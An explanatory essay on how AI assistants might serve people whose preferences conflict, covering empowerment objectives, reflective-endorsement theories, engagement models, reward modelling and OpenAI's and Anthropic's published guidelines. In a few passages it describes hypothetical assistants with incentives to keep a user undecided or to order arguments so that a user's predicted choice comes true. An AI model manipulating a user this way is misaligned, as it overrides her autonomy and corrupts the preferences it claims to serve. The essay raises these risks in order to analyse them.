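The assistant in the paper learns to maximise this quantity over time. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91, while an assistant that inferred its partner's reward scored 39 and one that acted at random scored 69. In two other kitchens it scored 72 and 8.4, while the reward-inferring assistant scored 60 and 6.0. The partners were all simulated, and the reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline, since it did worse than random behaviour in the cramped kitchen. The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people do on average by their own goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over every possible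 outcome, but people are more likely to want flight B than flight E.

This version of empowerment depends on what the person actually does. If Alice chooses between A and D at random, her empowerment is one bit. If she always buys A, it falls to zero, even though all four flights are still on sale. An assistant that could influence her would therefore have a reason to keep her undecided. An older version avoids this by using channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any pattern of behaviour could produce. With four flights on sale, that stays at two bits whatever she decides.

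*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity doesn't account for people's limited rationality or for whether they can reach their goals. Forty flights on a confusing website give Alice more capacity than four clear ones, but she may be less likely to get a flight she wants. The paper instead bases its measure of power on a person's ability to bring about whatever conditions she might want, and combines this across people and over time.

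*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to complete only text it can predict with high confidence, so that people can skip the boilerplate and make the important design decisions themselves. By the same rule, an assistant would fill in Alice's name and passport number and leave the choice of flight to her. But if her last six tickets were all cheap, it might predict her choice of flight too, and fill it in while she was having second thoughts.

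### Refining values before acting

While the assistant holds the seats, Alice can think about what she wants. London and Mohseni's theorem on refining one's values shows why this can be worth doing. In their model, a person considers an option in more detail and notices that it covers two different options, which she values at u₁ and u₂. Before she does this, her value for the original option should equal the average she expects to find:

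U(option) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Here q is the probability she gives to the first version. If the two might differ in value, E[max(u₁, u₂)] is greater than U(option), because she can choose the better one instead of accepting the average. Suppose Alice values flight B at −35, then realises she could spend the stopover either in the terminal or with a friend who lives nearby. If she expects one of these to be worth 10 points more than −35 and the other 10 points less, thinking it over is worth 10 points, even if she doesn't yet know which is which.

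London and Mohseni show that if thinking has a downside and each round of it helps less than the last, the person should continue until the downside of another round outweighs its benefit. If that is true of even the first round, she should choose without further thought.

Another of their theorems applies directly to conflicting values. Sometimes a more detailed look reveals an option that is at least as good as the others on every value and better on at least one. Alice might realise that she doesn't mind hours on a plane, only evenings away from home. If flight A, the cheapest, leaves after her bedtime and lands in the morning, it takes up none of her evenings, and she can book it without putting a price on her time.

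The theorem shows only that this can happen with positive probability if she considers it possible, and that probability might be tiny. It also concerns people who are working out what they already care about, which London and Mohseni distinguish from experiences that transform a person's values.

### When waiting is a choice

A hold on an airline seat keeps every option open until it expires, but with many decisions, waiting can remove some of the options. The OECD points out that a government can postpone spending on climate change until the science improves, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime.

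Consider a woman who is divided about having children. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that she will come to want a child. An outcome scores 100 if it matches what she comes to want and 0 if it doesn't. Trying for a child now then scores 70 on average, and deciding against it scores 30. If she waits a year, she has a 10% chance of making up her mind, but also a probability d of losing the ability to have a child. Waiting scores:

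30d + (1 − d) × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70) = 73 − 43d

She should wait only if d, the chance that she loses the ability to have children that year, is below about 7%. Now suppose she is evenly divided. Deciding either way scores 50, while waiting scores 55 − 5d, which is higher unless she is certain to lose the ability that year. By this calculation she should wait every year, and she may well end up childless without having decided to be.

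The methods for preserving options make this worse. The impact formula compares each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing has no impact by definition, even in the year when the chance to have children disappears. Empowerment can also favour childlessness, since parents have less freedom in how they spend their time and money. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns of this problem, noting that a family with a child has fewer places to go on holiday and that nobody wants an assistant to obstruct people who want children.

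An assistant can help by telling her roughly when waiting will start to close off one of the options, and by pointing out that waiting another year is a choice with its own risks. She may learn some things only by becoming a parent, and parenthood may change what she values, so even long reflection beforehand may not settle the matter. If she decides to try for a child while still torn, the assistant should help her do it, even though this closes off more options than waiting would.

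### The cost of options, and who decides which ones matter

Keeping options open takes attention as well as money. If Alice spends ten minutes a day comparing the flights, she loses 1.5 points a day under the time reward. After twelve days she has lost more than the 17 points she could gain by making up her mind.

Some people would also rather not have certain options. In Kreps's theory, adding an item never makes a menu worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the theory to people who sometimes prefer commitment. For example, the dieter who asked her assistant to refuse later requests for fast food prefers a menu of salads to a menu of salads and burgers, because she expects the burgers to tempt her. An assistant that kept the burgers available to preserve her freedom would override a choice she had already made.

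Someone also has to decide which options are worth keeping, because counting them isn't enough. If the airline offered a choice of sixteen seats on flight D, Alice could have four bits of empowerment and still have no way to save money. Random reward functions worked in Turner and colleagues' small simulations, but they could lead a real assistant to spend Alice's money protecting options she would never use. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' example, the choice between flour and dough depends on whether pasta counts as an option worth keeping, and the designer settles that by choosing how to combine the sources.

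Dekel and colleagues' result suggests a way to leave more of this to Alice. They prove that a person's preferences between menus determine an essentially unique set of future preferences that she acts as if she might have. The assistant could therefore ask Alice which seats she would pay to hold. If she would pay to hold A and D but not C, she seems to expect to settle firmly on either money or time. If she wouldn't pay to hold any, she may not expect to change her mind, or she may want the decision over with, and the assistant should stop holding seats for her.

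Alice can also choose what happens if she is still undecided when the hold expires. The earlier calculation used B, the assistant's compromise, as the default, but she might prefer the cheapest flight, or to let all the seats go and stay at home.

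## Serving the self the person would endorse on reflection

While the assistant holds seats, it could also try to work out which flight Alice would choose if she had all the facts and a free weekend to think, and then book that one. It would output the preferences she endorses on reflection, or would endorse if she took the time to reflect. But people who recommend this have at least three different targets in mind, which can lead to different flights.

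### Three targets

A value learner could target the desire that the person now identifies with. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, a kind of meta-preference. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, but have no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

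He illustrates these with three addicts who all take the drug. An unwilling addict wants to take it and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. A wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. A willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. A learner that relied on behaviour would treat all three alike. One that served the desire each man identifies with would help the unwilling addict quit and leave the willing addict alone, but it would have no basis for choosing between the wanton's desires. It would have the same problem with someone whose second-order desires conflicted so badly that he had no second-order volition.

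Another target is what a better-informed version of the person would want for her, an approach known as ideal-advisor theory. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving a person, A, full information about herself and her circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about how to get what she wants. He calls the result A+. On his account, A's good is whatever A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's place. What A+ wants for herself doesn't count, because their situations differ. For example, A+ has no use for more information even when A does.

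In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Lonnie-Plus, an imaginary, better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and knows that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Those facts also explain the recommendation.

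A more ambitious target is what the person would want after becoming wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a powerful AI should serve what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Much of the proposal makes sense for one person too. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. He calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really because he hates him. Fred also hopes to grow into someone who hates nobody. That future Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.

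These targets can lead to different choices for Alice. If she wishes that fares didn't bother her so much, the desire she identifies with is the one for speed, which favours flight D. A fully informed Alice might know that D lands two hours from her hotel and recommend C. If Alice spent a month thinking about why she travels so much, she might cancel the trip. A designer who promises to serve her "reflective preferences" still has to specify which target the assistant should act on.

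### The argument for it

The case for serving the reflective self goes roughly like this:

1. Some of what a person wants rests on ignorance, haste or confusion, and reflection removes these errors.
2. People accept the results of their own reflection as what they really want.
3. Reflection leads to one answer, which a learner can discover.
4. So a learner that acts on this answer serves the person by her own standards.

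People often leave out the premise that reflection leads to one answer, but it matters most when someone's preferences conflict. If Alice reached two answers on reflection, the assistant would still have to choose between them.

Fred's example makes trusting informed desires look obvious, because once he knows where the diamond is, he wants box B and won't feel that anyone has overruled him. Railton gives a more general reason to trust such desires. Someone who wonders whether she is right to want something usually suspects that she knows too little or that one striking feature has captivated her. Learning that she would still want it with full information should ease that worry.

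The philosopher David Enoch asks why anybody should improve a person's desires before relying on them. He draws a comparison with checking a watch's battery, quoted in a reader's comment on gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism*. Checking the battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if Alice's wants determine what is good for her, it seems they can't be mistaken.

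The objection is easy to answer for Fred. He wants box A only because he thinks the diamond is in it, so giving him box B follows from what he already wants. Alice's wish to save money may be similar if she has misjudged how much she has in the bank. If she simply cares about thrift, the objection is harder to answer. Her second-order desires might supply a reason to correct that preference, but the correction would then rest on something else she wants rather than on an error found by reflection.

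### Comparing lives from one standpoint

To give a single answer, an advisor must be able to compare all the options from one point of view. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable.

Sobel's objection is easiest to see with a large decision, such as whether to have children. The advisor needs to know what each life would be like, and Sobel thinks that some of this knowledge comes only from living it. If the advisor lives the possible lives one after another and raises a family first, she can't then experience the childless life as it would have been, because she remembers her children. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, she may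 recall judging parenthood better when she was a parent and her freedom better when she was childless. She still needs a way to choose between the two judgments.

Giving an ideal advisor more time and a better memory may not help. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limits we would remove from the advisor help shape our capacity to value things. Someone with unlimited time, for example, might see little reason to care about an evening at home.

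Rosati also doubts that an informed self's advice has authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that Rosati thinks a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. A person's ideals can also conflict with her current motives, and Rosati thinks full-information accounts deal badly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the informed self would take them into account.

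The advisor's verdict may also depend on how she takes in the facts. Richard Brandt's version of the theory involves "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures every relevant fact that the science of her day supports. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) objects that there are many ways to picture the same fact, and they may affect her desires differently. Alice could picture flight A as nine hours in a cramped seat or as a novel and a long nap. Both pictures are accurate, and neither is the only correct one. Loeb (1995) objects instead that restricting the facts to current science makes what is good for someone depend on when she lives.

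Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. *Against utilitarianism* argues that Sobel demands an advisor who never errs, a standard that no ethical system meets. A commenter on the essay adds that if well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable.

These replies work well enough for flights, since Alice doesn't need to know every life she could lead to learn that flight D lands far from her hotel. They help much less with the decision about children. If the woman's informed selves disagree and the two lives are incomparable, that result is true of her situation, but it gives the learner several verdicts to choose from instead of one.

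### Hearing the arguments in a different order

Reflection takes time, so Alice has to consider some arguments before others. Suppose she currently values an hour at $1.50, which makes C her best flight, and there are two arguments she hasn't heard.

According to the evenings argument, free evenings are among the few things she can't buy back later. She accepts it only if she already values an hour at $1 or more, and it then raises that value to $4. According to the savings argument, the savings from cheap fares would add up to a month off work. She accepts it only if she values an hour at $2 or less, and it then lowers that value to $0.20.

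| Order | After one argument | After both | Best flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings, then savings | $4 | $4 | D |
| Savings, then evenings | $0.20 | $0.20 | A |

She ends up wanting the most expensive flight if she hears the evenings argument before the savings argument, and the cheapest if she hears them in the opposite order. Either way, she has heard both arguments, made no factual error and reached a view that hearing either argument again wouldn't change. She would also endorse each step as she took it. The numbers are artificial, but it isn't strange for a persuasive argument to change what someone will find persuasive next.

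Railton says we can often tell how a small change in someone's beliefs would affect what she wants. He suggests that we might work out what she would want if fully informed by going through a series of such changes. But he admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also suggests that all of a person's beliefs together might determine her desires. In the example they wouldn't, unless the price she puts on an hour is itself a belief about some fact.

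A learner could average over the possible orders of the arguments, as Armstrong does with meta-preferences. The average of $4 and $0.20 is $2.10, so the assistant would book flight C. Alice would have chosen that flight before she heard either argument, but both of her reflective selves would reject it.

The assistant could also pick an order for the arguments, but it would then be choosing the flight, even if all it did was show Alice one argument at the top of the page and the other at the bottom. *On the limits of idealized values* lists other procedures for idealising a person's attitudes, including giving her all the relevant information, removing her biases, and letting representatives of different perspectives negotiate or vote. Each could favour a different flight. Alice's conflict between time and money then becomes a conflict between procedures, which she has probably never thought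 about.

Yudkowsky's proposal handles this sensibly by measuring an extrapolated volition's *spread* (how unpredictable it is) and *muddle* (how far it contradicts itself). For example, someone who would reject a banana if you gave her one, and complain if you didn't, is muddled about bananas. When spread or muddle is too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop guessing and call a programmer. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made, he wants it to leave their options open. An assistant could apply the same rule by simulating Alice's reflection in several orders. If the answers differ, it should report that reflection hasn't settled the matter.

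### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, and sets off in a canoe to do it. When two men looking for runaways ask about the man on his raft, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

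The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Huck to argue that a person can act for good reasons without recognising them as good. On her reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a fellow human being while travelling with him, and he responds to that even though doing so goes against his explicit moral beliefs. Huck regards this response as weakness, but on her reading it is to his credit.

Huck's case challenges the assumption that the reflective side of a conflict is the better one. A learner that served the desire Huck identifies with would treat his sympathy for Jim like an addict's craving and help him overcome it. Frankfurt's theory doesn't rule this out. He allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, and he says these volitions need not express a moral view.

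Ideal-advisor theorists can reply that Huck hasn't reflected enough. A fully informed Huck would know what slavery is like for Jim, and would probably lose the false beliefs that support it. This reply seems right, but only if Huck's conviction rests on false beliefs about facts. Railton concedes that a person's objective interests might include things that others find repulsive, since some people may be made that way.

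Yudkowsky's criteria conflict in Huck's case. Knowing more would probably turn Huck against slavery, but he wishes he were a respectable boy who returns other people's property. A learner that took this wish at face value could make him worse.

Something similar can happen when nobody else is involved. A woman with an eating disorder may sincerely endorse her strict rules about food and see her hunger as no real part of her. An assistant that always sided with the rules because they were deliberate would help her starve. The dieter who wants protection from fast food is in a different position, but to establish that, the assistant has to look at what her rule does to her, not just notice that it is the more reflective of her two preferences.

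### Whether there is a rational self underneath

Some economists use a version of the reflective self. When a person chooses inconsistently, they treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes each of us has a perfectly rational agent inside, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They don't think psychology gives us any reason to believe this agent exists.

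In one experiment, students who had received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for ownership to make so much difference, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Removing the irrationality won't reveal a correct price unless the students had one.

Infante and colleagues illustrate the point with Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to rank them, because there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If he can't rank them, he makes no error in reasoning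 by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to make up a ranking that Joe doesn't already have.

They also examine a real case of reflection. The decision theorist Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These two preferences violate his own theory of rational choice. Savage restated the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets and noticed that only eleven tickets mattered in either problem. For those eleven, both problems offered the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure money, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

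Infante and colleagues don't object to what Savage did, but they point out that he settled a conflict between two preferences by consulting a third, which he happened to trust more. Another person could accept the same theory, start from a different framing and revise the other choice. Savage endorsed his new preferences on reflection, but this doesn't show that he had them all along.

This criticism also applies to psychologists' distinction between the fast, automatic System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2. Infante and colleagues note that System 2 probably evolved later, as an addition to System 1. It may help solve difficult problems without having a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

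*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without relying on an inner agent, basing its account on structural rather than procedural rationality. On one natural understanding, a person is structurally rational if their attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. An economist could then ask which preferences would fit together best without assuming that an inner agent already holds them. This removes the odd psychology, but fitting together is a weak requirement. Alice's preferences would be equally consistent whether she valued an hour at $4 or $0.20.

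Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When confusing tariffs lead households to pay more than they need to for the same energy, it's reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. Infante and colleagues also don't object to a professional making a client's preferences consistent in order to use a particular decision model, as long as the professional doesn't claim to have discovered the client's true preferences. An assistant could similarly treat buying flight E, which is slower and more expensive than B, as a likely mistake. If it puts a price on Alice's time to compare the other flights, it should call that price an assumption.

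### One user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the user of an online platform as a divided self. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest might want more, or might hope the host will move the bowl. A host who judges by what the guest ate will refill it.

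In the model, a user looks at a stream of items, such as short videos. Each item may appeal to the user's impulsive system 1, be valuable to their deliberate system 2, or both. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there too long.

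Four quantities describe a visit. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Finally, p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. A visit then has two phases. System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that, system 1 keeps the user watching for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs system 2 the W it could have had elsewhere. So:

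Expected value to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The platform can make its content more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness p | Items watched | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
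| 0.9 | None | 0 |

As moreishness rises, engagement doubles while the value to system 2 falls to zero. The user then suddenly quits, although the platform had recorded only longer and longer visits until that point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always gives system 2 zero value.

Longer visits can also mean the user is better off. If p is zero and the platform raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 by offering content that holds system 2's interest, the user again watches ten items on average, but the visit is worth 10 to system 2. A platform that sees only the length of visits can't distinguish this visit from the moreish one that is worth nothing, even if it cares only about its users' welfare.

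Moreishness isn't always bad, either. Suppose more moreish content is also more valuable, so that v is 2 + 0.8p. With W and q as in the table, the value to system 2 rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide only up to a point, and the platform can't find that point from engagement alone.

A 2025 audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, provides some evidence of this gap outside the model. It found that the platform's engagement-based ranking amplified angry and hostile political content, and that users didn't prefer the political tweets the ranking selected for them. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it might also have reinforced echo chambers.

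The model assumes that system 2 is the right target. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one might say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. The mathematics shows what happens to system 2 when a platform maximises engagement, but it doesn't show that system 2's preferences should take priority. If the designers also counted system 1's enjoyment, some of the long visits in the table would look better.

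The assumption is plausible for someone who regrets spending the whole evening on short videos. It would be wrong for Huck, whose deliberate side wants to turn Jim in. The model also gives system 2 a single, settled standard of value, so it doesn't cover a person with two sincere values. If, after careful thought, Alice cares about both her savings and her evenings, both values belong to system 2, and protecting system 2 from system 1 won't settle which flight the assistant should book.

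### Endorsement given and endorsement predicted

Alice might reflect and then tell the assistant what she has decided. Or the assistant might predict what she would decide and act on that, which doesn't require her to do anything.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law had a language model guide people through a dialogue in which they criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted from it. Another language model then used each person's dialogue to judge new behaviour on their behalf. In studies with 30 participants, this was 9% to 12% more accurate than a similar method without the reflective dialogue. This is a good reason to let people reflect before a system learns from them, though better predictions don't show whether the dialogue uncovered people's preferences or helped create them.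 The guided exercise that Wen and Ma tested in 2026 also made participants' values clearer, which is a benefit either way.

Asking for a person's actual endorsement respects her autonomy if she can disagree, stop, or remain undecided. But the assistant still influences the outcome by choosing which facts to mention and in what order. Railton compares the problem to measurement in science, where an instrument can disturb what it measures. Giving someone new information, or even just asking her to reflect, may change the desires one hoped to observe. The assistant could reduce its influence by showing Alice the arguments about both evenings and savings before asking for her view, and by telling her if its simulations suggest that the order matters.

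Alice's endorsement also shouldn't bind her indefinitely. Bob, once the videos had converted him, would sincerely endorse watching more of them, and the willing addict endorses his craving. A considered "yes" is good evidence of what someone thinks at the time, but a learner that treats it as final will hold them to it more firmly than to an impulsive choice, because the reflection behind it seems to justify ignoring later objections. The assistant should record when Alice gave her endorsement and what she knew then, and let her withdraw it without having to prove that she has reflected enough.

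Predicted endorsement does much worse on autonomy. If Alice protests that she wants the cheap flight, an assistant that serves her imagined reflective self can dismiss the protest as insufficiently reflective. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in one another's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept that. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, but an assistant that books flights is much more like the person helping a friend.

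A prediction can also lock in a person's preferences, even though it's supposed to allow for change. The learner models Alice's reflection from what it has already observed of her, so it may leave out the conversation or new job that would have changed her mind. It can also be too confident. A learner that simulated only the case where she hears the evenings argument before the savings argument would be certain that she would choose D. If the designers reward it for predicting correctly, it has an incentive to make sure she hears the arguments in that order.

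Yudkowsky's notion of *distance* helps decide how far to trust a prediction. The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the prediction once someone explained it, medium if she would need a lot of education and argument, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He also thinks that as distance grows, a recommendation to do something should lose weight much faster than a warning. If an incomprehensibly wise future self would value cheesecake enormously, that is little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is some reason not to destroy the cheesecake they have.

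Short-distance predictions are the most reliable, and an assistant has the least need to act on them by itself. If Alice would change her mind as soon as she heard that D lands two hours from her hotel, the assistant can tell her. She then makes the decision herself, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect her trip. With a medium-distance prediction, such as that she would cancel the trip after a month's thought, the assistant could ask whether she wants to talk about why she is going. If she says no, it should keep booking her flights.

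In the remaining cases, the assistant can't reach Alice and the choice can't wait. Suppose she has asked for D, and while she is asleep the airline moves it to an airport six hours from her destination. She can still switch to C for free, but only within the next hour. Doing nothing would follow her instruction literally, much like handing Fred the empty box. If she can switch back later, the assistant has good reason to switch her to C and to tell her when she wakes up that it guessed.

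## How present AI assistants treat a person in two minds

Today's AI assistants combine several of the six outputs. Developers train them partly with a single reward function, but may want them to ask questions, state their guesses or defer when talking to someone. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how they want their assistants to behave, and both cover some cases in which a person's wishes conflict.

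### Raters who can't decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how developers usually train an assistant. They first train a language model on a huge collection of text. They then collect people's judgments of its answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use the predictions as a reward in further training. Many developers now also use training material based on documents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but human feedback is still central.

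Researchers call the second model a reward model. In the standard version, raters see two answers and have to pick one. The reward model gives each answer a single number r, and the probability that a rater picks answer x over answer y is:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1. Suppose raters compare an answer that recommends flight A with one that recommends flight D, and each answer gets half the votes. The best-fitting reward model then scores the two equally. But the votes could split this way because half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer D, because every rater is torn and picks at random, or because nobody cares. The reward model gives each answer only one number, so it can't distinguish these three cases.

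Now suppose that all the raters are torn, but 60% pick D because that answer reads more smoothly. Its score will be about 0.4 higher. This small difference can grow when the developers train the assistant to earn high scores. A common method also penalises the assistant for straying from its earlier behaviour, in which case training multiplies the odds of x over y by:

e^((r(x) − r(y)) / λ)

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. If λ is 0.1, an assistant that used to recommend A and D equally often will now recommend D about 98% of the time, although no rater really preferred it.

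Letting raters say they can't decide would help, as it did in Flanigan and Si's simulations. But a model that gives each answer a single score can only record indecision as a near tie, so it still wouldn't distinguish raters who are torn from raters who don't care. The scores also describe raters in general rather than Alice. If she is the one who can't decide, the assistant's response depends a lot on how it has learned to treat the person it is talking to.

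### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company describing this as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Another of the five values, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

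One of the rules fits the dieter's case almost exactly. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers a user who has told GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake and acknowledges the earlier instruction, GPT should order it. If they ask without mentioning the instruction, GPT should check with them first. The later wish takes precedence, as it does on the simplest account of autonomy, but only after the person has acknowledged the earlier one.

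A check like this helps someone who has forgotten her own rule. It does much less for the dieter, who made hers because she expected to want to break it. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's rule is a valid option, but people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, or at least make their commitments take some effort to undo. Requiring a day's notice before a commitment is lifted would make it harder to undo.

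When GPT expects someone to regret a request, such as one to send an angry email, it should raise considerations the person may have missed and help them reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made" or use it to override them. OpenAI worries that a model which privately works out what someone "really" wants would put its own judgment in place of theirs.

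OpenAI's approach is for GPT to show people what it infers from their past. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants help comparing job offers. GPT can use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. Similarly, it could tell Alice that it is comparing flights on the assumption that price still matters most to her.

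That works well if Alice knows what she wants, because she can spot a wrong assumption. If she is undecided, she may accept the assumption just because it is already there. It would be safer to show her two assumptions, one based on what she said and one based on her receipts, and tell her that they favour different flights.

When a request is ambiguous, GPT should try to cover both readings, and ask if it needs to. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants chicken pad thai, and their old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. GPT should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. As thezvi complains, many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. Someone with a severe peanut allergy isn't in two minds about peanuts, so the example doesn't help GPT decide what to do if Alice says she doesn't know which flight she wants.

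OpenAI wants GPT to be open about what it infers, ask when in doubt, and then defer to the person. OpenAI says it relies on instructions because it values human autonomy. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a great many people.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new rules. In tests against an earlier version of the rules, OpenAI measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour, from tone to safety, so a model could score well while handling people in two minds badly.

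### Claude's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, because situations often arise that the rules were not written for. It acknowledges that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable.

Anthropic wants Claude to pay attention to five things when someone makes a request. Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Final goals are the deeper reasons for the request. Background desiderata are standards the person wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping code in the same programming language. Autonomy is the person's right to make decisions about their own life, and wellbeing is their long-term flourishing.

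A person's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing usually favour the same response when her wishes agree, but for the dieter they conflict. She wants a burger now, and her final goal is better health. What she eats is her own business, which favours ordering it, while concern for her long-term wellbeing favours at least mentioning her earlier request. Anthropic wants Claude to balance such considerations without being paternalistic, but doesn't attach weights to them. It calls the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one".

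The dieter could therefore find Claude's behaviour harder to predict than GPT's. Under OpenAI's rule, she knows that acknowledging her earlier instruction will get her the burger. Claude has more discretion to consider whether she is giving in to a craving or has changed her mind, the distinction that mattered for Ulysses contracts, but it can get this wrong.

Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what a person wants, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Sometimes Claude can offer a few options instead of asking. For example, a person who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Similarly, Claude could show Alice both B and C when either might suit her.

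Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if it is of a kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to become a better programmer may not endorse having Claude write it for them. By this test, Claude could choose Alice's flight if she would, on reflection, be happy to leave such choices to an assistant, even if she has no idea which flight she prefers. Someone deciding whether to have children might also want to be told what to do, but fewer people would endorse leaving that decision to Claude.

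### Conversations that put a person's judgment at risk

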